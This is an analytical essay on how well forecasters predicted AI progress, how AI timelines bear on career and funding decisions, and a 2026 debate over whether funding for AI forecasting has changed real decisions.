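People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what would happen in 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and many were early in AI careers. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far earlier than most of the institute's experts expect anything similar.

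Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
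| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The biggest miss was on Cybench. Some respondents hadn't looked at the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because such scores would suggest that a model could be used for cyberattacks.

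Some of this accuracy came from late information. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above. The same forecasters would have looked much less accurate if the survey had closed in mid-December.

Other forecasters' predictions for FrontierMath were far too high. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, 15 people predicted that the year's best score would be 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and had thought even 75% reasonable, partly because they read too much into o3. A small group on Metaculus also overestimated the RE-Bench score, predicting 1.25.

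Yet the Metaculus forecast for revenue was $16.3 billion, almost the same as the survey's and also far below the outcome. AI Digest had supplied an out-of-date starting figure, but this explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. That would have brought it from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

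The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The forecast about weapons was too low largely because respondents didn't expect models to give much help to people without expertise. Biosecurity experts similarly underestimated AI in the institute's epidemic study, where they expected it to take until 2030 to cross a threshold it had already crossed.

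### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute has written that most forecasters substantially underestimate progress in AI's capabilities, but that the evidence on adoption, social effects and risk is less clear. The tournament and the panel's forecast of time horizons fit the claim about capabilities well. The 2025 survey doesn't, because its median forecast was about right on benchmarks and some enthusiasts predicted too much progress. Accuracy seems to depend a great deal on who is forecasting. Superforecasters and a broad range of experts have tended to predict slower progress than occurred, while people who already expected rapid progress have been closer.

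The evidence on predictions of AI's effects is mixed because people expected too little revenue and too much public concern. The *AI 2027* team found a similar pattern when it graded its own predictions in August 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that the scenario's largest error was to overestimate how much the public would care about AI. The team also found little sign that China had combined its AI projects and made acquiring computing power a top priority, as the scenario had predicted it would by mid-2026. Both groups expect a great deal from AI and seem to have assumed that other people would notice sooner than they did. These are only two cases, and the *AI 2027* team suspects that it chose a poor measure of public attention.

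Three months later, the same group decided that it had underestimated something more important: how much AI was speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted a METR report as showing that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Under even their most aggressive model, from August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. They all now expect that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

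How wrong their August model was depends on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate, which was the biggest single reason for a large change in these forecasts.

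### Forecasts against the latest time horizons

Kinniment and colleagues also tested public models on new, harder tasks. Horizons at 50% success now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from that date, they would have reached about seven hours in November 2026. Extrapolating the trend was hard to beat in the tournament, but here it would have predicted roughly a quarter of the longest measured horizon.

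With 2026 almost over, the new figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median forecast of 24 for the end of the year and far below her March guess of more than 100. She seems to have overcorrected after a strong result from one model, as some FrontierMath forecasters did after o3. A better model could still appear in December, and METR changed its tasks between the forecast and the result, so the comparison is imperfect.

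The measurement is also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That range includes the 20th to 80th percentiles of Cotra's January forecast (15 to 40 hours), but not her revised guess.

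Equal increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth through the first range is thus a poor reason to expect the same pace in the second.

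### From test scores to effects

The effects of AI usually matter more than its test scores for decisions about jobs, budgets or laws. We would like to know whether people who predict the scores well can also predict the effects.

The 2025 survey was a small test of calibration. Respondents could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of the ranges contained it across the five benchmarks, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. So respondents were almost perfectly calibrated about benchmarks but overconfident about AI's effects. Epoch AI suggests that one reason was a lack of good data on effects to extrapolate from.

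The test is smaller than it looks. The 684 ranges for the benchmarks covered only five outcomes, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tend to rise together. The forecasts of effects covered only two outcomes. If revenue had grown threefold instead of almost fivefold, the same respondents would have seemed well calibrated about revenue too.

Accurate predictions of benchmark scores also don't show whose larger picture of AI is right. People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is how well benchmarks represent progress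 towards human-level AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that these tasks closely represent real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Its November study therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six recent models on work from its own office. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees,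 including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

The gap between benchmark results and real work may be very large. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate that the best model in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. His central estimates for real work were about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. The comparison is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is his own reconstruction and he had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. But even if the true gap is a tenth as large, someone who predicted the benchmarks perfectly could still have badly misjudged how much work companies would hand over to AI.

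Forecasters can also underestimate AI's commercial success. The companies' revenue grew much faster than the survey's respondents predicted, even though they predicted most of the benchmark scores well. Customers evidently found enough uses for the models, which still fail at much ordinary work. Lowering the revenue forecast because benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness would have made it less accurate.

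More forecasts have yet to be checked. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The tournament's next questions fall due in 2030. They include the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters put the chance of him saying so at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

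## Which choices depend on when powerful AI arrives?

Someone deciding whether to start a five-year PhD has reason to care when powerful AI will arrive, but a company deciding whether to fix a security flaw this week doesn't. People who work on reducing the risks of AI disagree about how many of their own choices depend on when it arrives. Most of the published reasoning is about their work, but much of it applies to any career or budget that takes years to produce results.

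### The case that timelines rarely matter

johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, made the case for alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He expected a competent team to need at most 18 months to build, test and deploy whatever the best current idea was. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should keep looking for better ideas, and it hardly matters whether they have ten years or a hundred.

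Recruitment has a later cut-off, because the choice between a brilliant beginner and an experienced researcher depends on AGI's arrival date only if it might come within about five years. The beginner may need three to five years of study before making progress, while the experienced researcher can contribute now but may not improve much. He applied the same limit to a plan to buy up the world's AI chips, because manufacturers would soon respond by making more.

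Several readers objected. One thought the cut-off for starting a new research career was nearer ten years, since other people had worked out the principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers began experimenting. Another pointed out that the date affects which research is worth doing. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's language models, so studying how those models work inside will help. If it comes much later, it may use a design that nobody has invented yet. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters, but replied that people should forecast it directly.

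That reply is good advice whenever someone asks about a date but needs to know something else. Someone worried about losing their job needs to know which tasks employers will hand over to AI, and when. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone in an AI company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, a worker can learn little from the arrival date of AGI about when their own job will change.

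Timelines can also do harm when people treat the median date as a deadline. Suppose a project would do most of its good in 2029, and the median forecast for AGI is 2028. Someone who abandons it to look for a faster project gives up whatever it would have achieved before AGI, and ignores the 50% chance that AGI comes after 2028. They also lose the months they spend searching, and the faster project may well be worse, since otherwise they would probably have chosen it originally.

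When johnswentworth was writing, most forecasters were, by his account, very confident that AGI wouldn't take off within 18 months. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A beginner who started five years of study in August 2022 would finish in August 2027. Anyone who takes even the 35% figure seriously has therefore reached both of his cut-offs, and his rule now implies that timelines should affect what they do.

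### Plans that need time

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, claimed more broadly in 2022 that the right actions are "mostly insensitive to timeline variations". In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), simeon_c answered by listing strategies that depend on whether AGI comes before or after 2030. If it comes before 2030, one of the companies already trying to build it will probably succeed, and governments will have little time to pass strong laws. simeon_c therefore recommends working with those companies and recruiting people who can contribute within a few years. If it comes after 2030, more companies and some governments will be competing, and China is more likely to lead. Recruiting more generally, working with governments and building a safety community in China then look better.

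The date also affects how good a plan has to be before someone tries it. Suppose a funder wants a certain organisation to exist, but the available founders are good rather than ideal. The funder can wait two years for better founders if powerful AI is decades away, but if it is five years away, waiting would use up much of the time in which the organisation could help.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Several strategies do much better under some dates than others:

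| Strategy | Most valuable if automation comes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety plans using methods ready today | By 2027 | There is no time to develop new methods |
| Investing in today's leading AI companies | By 2027 | Rivals may overtake them later, or their share prices may crash |
| Outreach to school and college students | By 2035 or 2045 | Students need years to gain skills and influence |
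| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | By 2035 or 2045 | They can use these posts to reach more powerful ones |
| Building AI safety research in China | Later rather than sooner | The work is slow, and China's attitude is more likely to matter |

People also have to decide which date to prepare for. The most likely date isn't necessarily the best choice, because their work may achieve much more under one timeline than another. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected effect of someone's work under a given timeline.

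The usual argument for preparing for an early date is that few people are working on the problem now and the danger of an AI takeover is greater if powerful AI arrives early. But a later date gives people time to learn more and gather more resources. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that pace, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size from 2027 to 2035.

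Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a faster transition makes it more likely that a few people seize extreme power. Preventing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 case would be worth as much as preventing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might prevent that much more by working on the 2027 case. Funders probably can't, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, they can start new organisations and may eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

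These percentages are guesses about the value of entire futures, and Forethought presents them as rough. The distinction between workers and funders has a better basis because it depends mostly on how quickly each can use their resources. Two people with the same forecast can therefore be right to prepare for different dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly recommends that staff at AI companies concentrate on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates.

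For the field as a whole, Delaney suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. One reason is that people who prepare for an early date can usually change course if it passes without AGI, but those who prepare for a late date may have no time to switch. The exceptions are projects such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

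### Why one date misleads

A reader of simeon_c's post objected that nobody should have a single timeline when the dates are so uncertain. The reader argued that if someone's median date for AGI moves by two years, their probability of AGI by any particular year may move by only a few percentage points, which is rarely a reason to adopt a risky new strategy. simeon_c agreed that large funders should plan for the full range of dates, but thought this was too difficult for individuals and said they should aim to finish their part of the work by a chosen year.

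The philosopher Toby Ord develops the objection in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

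Someone who heard "2028" and someone who heard "2030, but possibly after 2050" would have made different plans from the same forecast. Kokotajlo's figures implied a 28% chance that the AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A policymaker who prepared only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have had a 65% chance of being unprepared.

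Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that the year in the title had been their most likely one and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord expects many people to consider the whole group discredited if 2027 passes quietly, because news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction.

Single dates also change too often for a five-year plan to follow each new median. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August the group wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that its timelines had barely changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later the group made the much larger revision that followed METR's report on Anthropic.

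Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He thinks most people should have a similarly broad range, because well-informed experts disagree so much and many are themselves very uncertain.

He warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely. The other is to wait for the experts to agree, which may not happen until powerful AI has almost arrived and only crude emergency measures are possible.

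Ord recommends hedging, which here means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. A foundation that sees a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years might spend 35% of its budget on projects that would produce results by then. If it spent its whole budget on them, it would be betting on early arrival. Ord believes that governments, universities and civil society hedge too little, and that people who already work on AI risk may be betting instead.

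Slow projects can survive this kind of planning surprisingly well. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five. Even if the book would be useless in that case, it keeps 80% of its expected value. In general, suppose a slow project is worth k times the best quick alternative, and q is the chance that AI arrives first and makes the slow project worthless. The slow project is still the better choice if

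k × (1 − q) > 1

If q is 20%, the book has to be worth at least 1.25 times as much as the quick alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time once they take AI into account.

The November forecasts make the book much harder to justify. If the book would be too late once AI outperforms top experts, and the chance of that happening before 2028 is 35–65%, then the book has to be worth 1.5 to 2.9 times as much as the alternative. These multiples are minimums, because the chance over five years must be higher.

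Not everyone accepts the new dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report is about the automation of AI research. Whether AI would soon surpass experts in every other field may depend on different obstacles, such as collecting data in those fields, and the report has no evidence about these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected other reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others remained sceptical. A reader who gives weight to all these views should still have a broad range of dates, but put more probability on the next two years than Ord did.

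### A master's degree, step by step

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, shows how the method can change the answer. Someone who wants to influence AI policy is choosing between a junior policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree, followed by a job in January 2029. The degree would make each year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. After that it would make no difference.

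If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and only work before then counts, taking the job now gives seven years at normal effectiveness, or 7 × 1 = 7. Taking the degree first gives five years at 1.4 times that effectiveness, or 5 × 1.4 = 7, so the two options tie.

When tlevin replaced the single date with a range of arrival dates, the degree came out slightly ahead. But for someone in policy, when the most important decisions about AI are made matters more than when powerful AI arrives. People will make some of those decisions before it arrives and others afterwards, when they choose how to use it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed a rough estimate that 15% of these decisions will come before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later.

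Someone who takes the job now works at normal effectiveness through the first three periods, which gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Someone who takes the degree misses the first period but is 40% more effective in the next two, which gives (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63. The final 40% is the same either way, so the degree is slightly better.

The last step is to adjust for leverage. tlevin guesses that work before 2029 achieves three times as much as work in 2029–36, because fewer people are involved now and it's easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. tlevin's guess for work after 2036 is a third as much. The first period now counts for 15 × 3 = 45, so the job scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree still scores 63. Rescaling the weights to add up to 100 again gives scores of about 87 and 61.

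| Method | Job now | Degree first | Yearly gain the degree needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arrival date | 7 | 7 | 40% |
| When decisions matter | 60 | 63 | 33% |
| When decisions matter, adjusted for leverage | 87 | 61 | 100% |

The last two rows use the same forecast of when decisions will matter and differ only in the guess about leverage. Changing that guess takes the degree from slightly better than the alternative to much worse. Under the new guess, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worth taking.

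Little evidence supports the guess. The multipliers in *Timelines to what?* come from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question inside the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. Forethought's case for early leverage is also strongest for experienced people, and someone choosing an entry-level job may not have much experience.

A rough estimate of the multiplier is enough. If work before 2029 is worth m times as much as work in 2029–36, the job scores 15m + 45 and the degree scores 63, so the job scores higher when m is above 1.2. Someone who is confident that m is at least 1.5 can take the job without working out whether it is 1.5 or 3.

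The same method shows that a small change in the timeline can change the choice for someone who rejects the leverage adjustment, but only a large one can for someone who accepts it. With no adjustment, the job wins if the share of important decisions before 2029 rises from 15% to about 17.5%. With a multiplier of 3, that share would have to fall from 15% to below about 7% for the degree to win, assuming the other periods grew in proportion. Greenblatt's shares date from before METR's November report. Someone who now puts 30% of the important decisions before 2029 should take the job even with no adjustment.

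### Finding the point where a choice flips

Before looking up another forecast, a person can write down the date or probability at which they would choose differently. Finding out which forecast to trust is worthwhile only if credible forecasts fall on both sides of that point.

Some advice already depends on when powerful AI will arrive. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein told young researchers in June that if AGI arrives within three years, a PhD followed by a postdoctoral post and tenure is no longer a safe career plan. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He concludes that most nontechnical work on AI safety won't produce results in time, and that people doing it should probably try to win a pause or sharp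 slowdown within six to 12 months by lobbying AI companies or California's government. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 would not have this reason to abandon slower work.

Both pieces of advice give a date, but neither specifies how likely powerful AI must be to arrive by then before someone should act. To find that probability, we need rough values for the options. Suppose a student is choosing between a job worth 1 unit a year and a five-year PhD worth nothing while it lasts and 2.5 units a year afterwards. Over ten years without powerful AI, the job is worth 10 units and the PhD 12.5. If powerful AI arrives at the end of the fifth year and makes all later work worthless, the job is worth 5 units and the PhD nothing.

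If the chance of that arrival is q, the job is worth 10 − 5q on average and the PhD is worth 12.5 × (1 − q). The two are equal when q is one third, and the PhD is worth more when q is lower. The student should therefore start the PhD if they accept Ord's one-in-five chance, and take the job if they accept the November forecasts.

But the student has assumed that powerful AI would make all later work worthless. If work instead keeps half its value, perhaps because employers adapt slowly, the job is worth 10 − 2.5q and the PhD 12.5 − 6.25q. The job then becomes the better choice when q is above 67%, instead of 33%. A student who thinks there is a 50% chance of powerful AI within five years would learn more from finding out what happens to scientists' jobs after it arrives than from another estimate of the date.

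## Do forecasting tournaments and expert panels change decisions about AI?

It's hard to tell whether a forecast has changed the plans of a government or an AI company, because outsiders rarely see how officials and executives make decisions. Donors have paid for tournaments, forecasting websites and expert panels in the hope of improving those decisions. In 2026, forecasters and grantmakers argued publicly about whether the money had improved them.

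### The argument over $100 million

Marcus Abramovitch, the former top-ranked Manifold forecaster who calls forecasting "mainly just a game", began the argument with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He estimates that donors in the effective altruism community have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He writes that donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens freed from cages, about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and AI bills that legislators passed or nearly passed. He says he knows of hardly any forecasts that led to demonstrably better decisions about something that matters.

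Abramovitch accepts that the early grants may have been reasonable, since one great success could have made up for many failures. But donors who reason this way have to stop giving when the successes don't come. He also thinks that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to teams that answer important questions rather than to websites and software.

Some replies disputed Abramovitch's total. He had listed the Swift Centre among the groups that received millions. The Centre replied that it had not, and that it earns most of its income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. He accepted the correction. Another commenter estimated that donors concerned with AI and the long-term future grant perhaps $10 million a year for forecasting, and that much only if projects such as *AI 2027* and METR are counted. A third commenter pointed out that a single fund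 had granted $15.9 million in 2025.

The totals differ partly because people define forecasting differently. Each person has to use the same definition for costs and benefits. Someone who leaves METR's budget out of the cost of forecasting can't count METR's influence as one of its successes.

A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, agreed that people had been more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but thought it too early to judge the results. This is a fair defence of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has existed for a little over three years, but a weaker one of forecasting tournaments in general, because US intelligence agencies began funding them in 2010.

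Some forecasting projects don't aim to guide decisions directly. Eli Lifland, who helped run the yearly surveys of AI forecasts, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post that the surveys are meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations, and who predicts it well. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey, guessed that other people spent 20 to 60 hours in total, and called the decision to run it borderline. A project that takes two weeks of work needs only a small benefit to be worthwhile, much smaller than a website that costs millions of dollars a year would need.

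### Four grades of evidence

People on both sides of the argument use "impact" for claims that need very different evidence. The weakest evidence is a citation, which shows that someone who writes for decision-makers knew about the forecast. Reported influence is stronger evidence, because someone involved in a decision, or in advising on it, says the forecast affected it.

Showing that a forecast changed a decision requires a record of what the decision-maker would otherwise have done. The strongest evidence is that the new choice worked out better than the old one would have. Such evidence is rare even in weather forecasting. Thornes calculated how much a highway authority would save on the M62 by acting on every frost forecast, but his calculation doesn't show that the authority did so.

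Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, agreed with many of Abramovitch's criticisms in his reply. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it", but listed evidence that it had affected decisions.

The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, reports from the research organisation RAND and major newspapers all cite the institute's work. But these citations don't show that the forecasts changed decisions, because such reports cite hundreds of sources and a government might have acted the same way if its advisers had never seen the forecast.

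Rosenberg claimed influence on more important decisions. He said the institute had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. Senior security officials, he added, had taken an interest in ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast, because its results suggested that AI might match the best human forecasters within about a year. The Swift Centre made similar claims, including that it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy.

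Neither organisation can publish most of the details. Abramovitch said he might change his mind if he saw them, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Rosenberg later said that the institute had shown its case studies mainly to its funders, who assessed them, and that he hoped to publish more over time.

Confidentiality is normal in this kind of work, so it isn't itself a reason to doubt Rosenberg, but it makes the evidence hard to weigh. Readers can't see how often clients ignored the institute's advice, or whether the forecasts changed clients' policies or merely supported ones they already preferred. Donors also need to know about the failures, which even an accurate account of the successes would leave out.

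Other commenters questioned whether the influence was good. One thought that the companies' scaling policies were weak, that the companies would have behaved much the same without the institute, and that its advice might have made the policies worse. The main example was the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a probability that the commenter considered absurdly low. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies was mostly on biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. That answers the complaint about extinction forecasts, but the two groups can agree and both be wrong, as they were when they underestimated AI in the institute's epidemic study.

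Both men have interests in the outcome. Rosenberg disclosed his position at the start of his reply, and Abramovitch warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. Abramovitch was arguing partly against his own interest, since he would gain status if people valued forecasting more. But he has written elsewhere that he works at Mechanize, an AI company, and spends much of his limited spare time on animal welfare, which may compete with forecasting for some donations. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to value evidence that outsiders can check over either man's testimony.

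### The benchmark grants

Rosenberg offered one example that outsiders can partly check. In late 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. It closed the programme in July 2024 after granting $25 million.

Open Philanthropy's public call for proposals cites the 2022 tournament. Experts who were worried about AI and experts who were sceptical made similar forecasts for benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU but disagreed about the danger, so even perfect scores on those tests would have done little to settle the disagreement. Open Philanthropy wanted harder, more realistic tasks whose results could change either group's mind about the danger.

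In this case the forecasts could be useful even though they were inaccurate. Participants greatly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but the argument for new tests depended on the two camps predicting similar scores, not on whether those predictions were right. Because scores rose faster than expected, the need for new tests was more urgent.

Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament played a role in the programme's conception and launch. Together with the citation, this is good evidence that the tournament influenced the programme. It does not establish that the tournament changed a decision, because nobody has published what Open Philanthropy would have done without it. The call also lists other reasons, including surprisingly rapid progress in language models and widespread criticism of existing tests, so Open Philanthropy might have launched the same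 programme anyway.

The two organisations also had close ties. Open Philanthropy thanked Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the tournament study, for comments on a draft, so some of the influence may have come from his advice. Under its new name, the grant-maker has commissioned research from the institute. It makes sense for a funder to use research it pays for, but a government with no such connection may be much harder to influence.

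Abramovitch suggested a way to put a value on such cases: estimate how much the changed decision was worth, and multiply by how much the institute increased the chance of the change. Suppose the $25 million did 20% more good in this programme than it would have done elsewhere, and the tournament raised the chance of the programme from 80% to 90%. The tournament's contribution was then worth

$25 million × 0.2 × 0.1 = $0.5 million

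If the grants did 50% more good and the tournament raised the chance from 40% to 90%, its contribution was worth $6.25 million. These numbers are invented, and the public record fits both calculations.

It's also unclear whether the programme led to better outcomes. Open Philanthropy recognised that better tests could speed up the development of dangerous AI, but decided that the benefits outweighed this risk. At least two of the grants went to professors who were developing AI agents themselves. Calling the programme a success would require evidence that the new tests improved decisions about AI enough to outweigh any risk they added by speeding up development.

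A companion programme invited researchers to collect expert forecasts about language models, and Coefficient Giving cited the tournament as an example of what it wanted. This is further evidence that the grant-maker valued the tournament. But a forecast that leads a donor to fund more forecasts helps only if someone eventually uses the new ones for something other than funding forecasting.

### Think tanks or malaria nets?

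Rosenberg objected to comparing forecasting research with malaria nets. He considers it closer to the work of think tanks, or of organisations such as Our World in Data that publish information for anyone to use. The benefits of such work are spread among many readers and hard to trace. Abramovitch replied that benefits that are hard to measure aren't necessarily impossible to measure, and that Rosenberg had given no reason to fund forecasting over other work with equally diffuse benefits.

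A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI forecasts has to compare the two, however awkward that is, but a foundation that has already set aside money for AI policy can compare forecasts with other AI research. After another commenter noted that Rosenberg's case rested mostly on AI, Rosenberg agreed that donors should compare his institute mainly with other AI projects.

He also argued that governments and donors spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it's reasonable to spend a very small part of that on better forecasts. Forecasting that costs $10 million and guides $1 billion of spending would pay for itself if it made that spending just over 1% more effective. But supporters of any research could make the same calculation, and a 1% improvement would be almost impossible to detect, so the argument doesn't establish that forecasting is worth its cost.

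Large tournaments also have to be compared with cheaper forecasts. Abramovitch thinks asking three smart people would be more useful than consulting a crowd. A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, replied that averaging even five forecasts captures much of the benefit of averaging many, and that we know this only because of forecasting research. In the platform's data, averaging reduced the mean squared error by about 60%. If five people forecast nearly as well as 500, forecasting research may have been worth funding even where large tournaments aren't.

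The Founders Pledge grantmaker investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and found that almost everyone consulted regarded good forecasts as a side effect. They cared more about choosing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking an argument into parts. A think tank could gain these benefits even if nobody used the final probabilities, but it might get most of them from a well-run meeting, so its forecasting practice should be compared with that.

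### Coefficient Giving closes its fund

Coefficient Giving had already closed its Forecasting Fund by the time people were debating Abramovitch's post. The first sign came on 25 February 2026, when it added a note to its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. It had planned to grant $8–10 million to these projects, but now announced that it was winding down the fund. It would still assess the applications but expected to support fewer of them.

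The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure.

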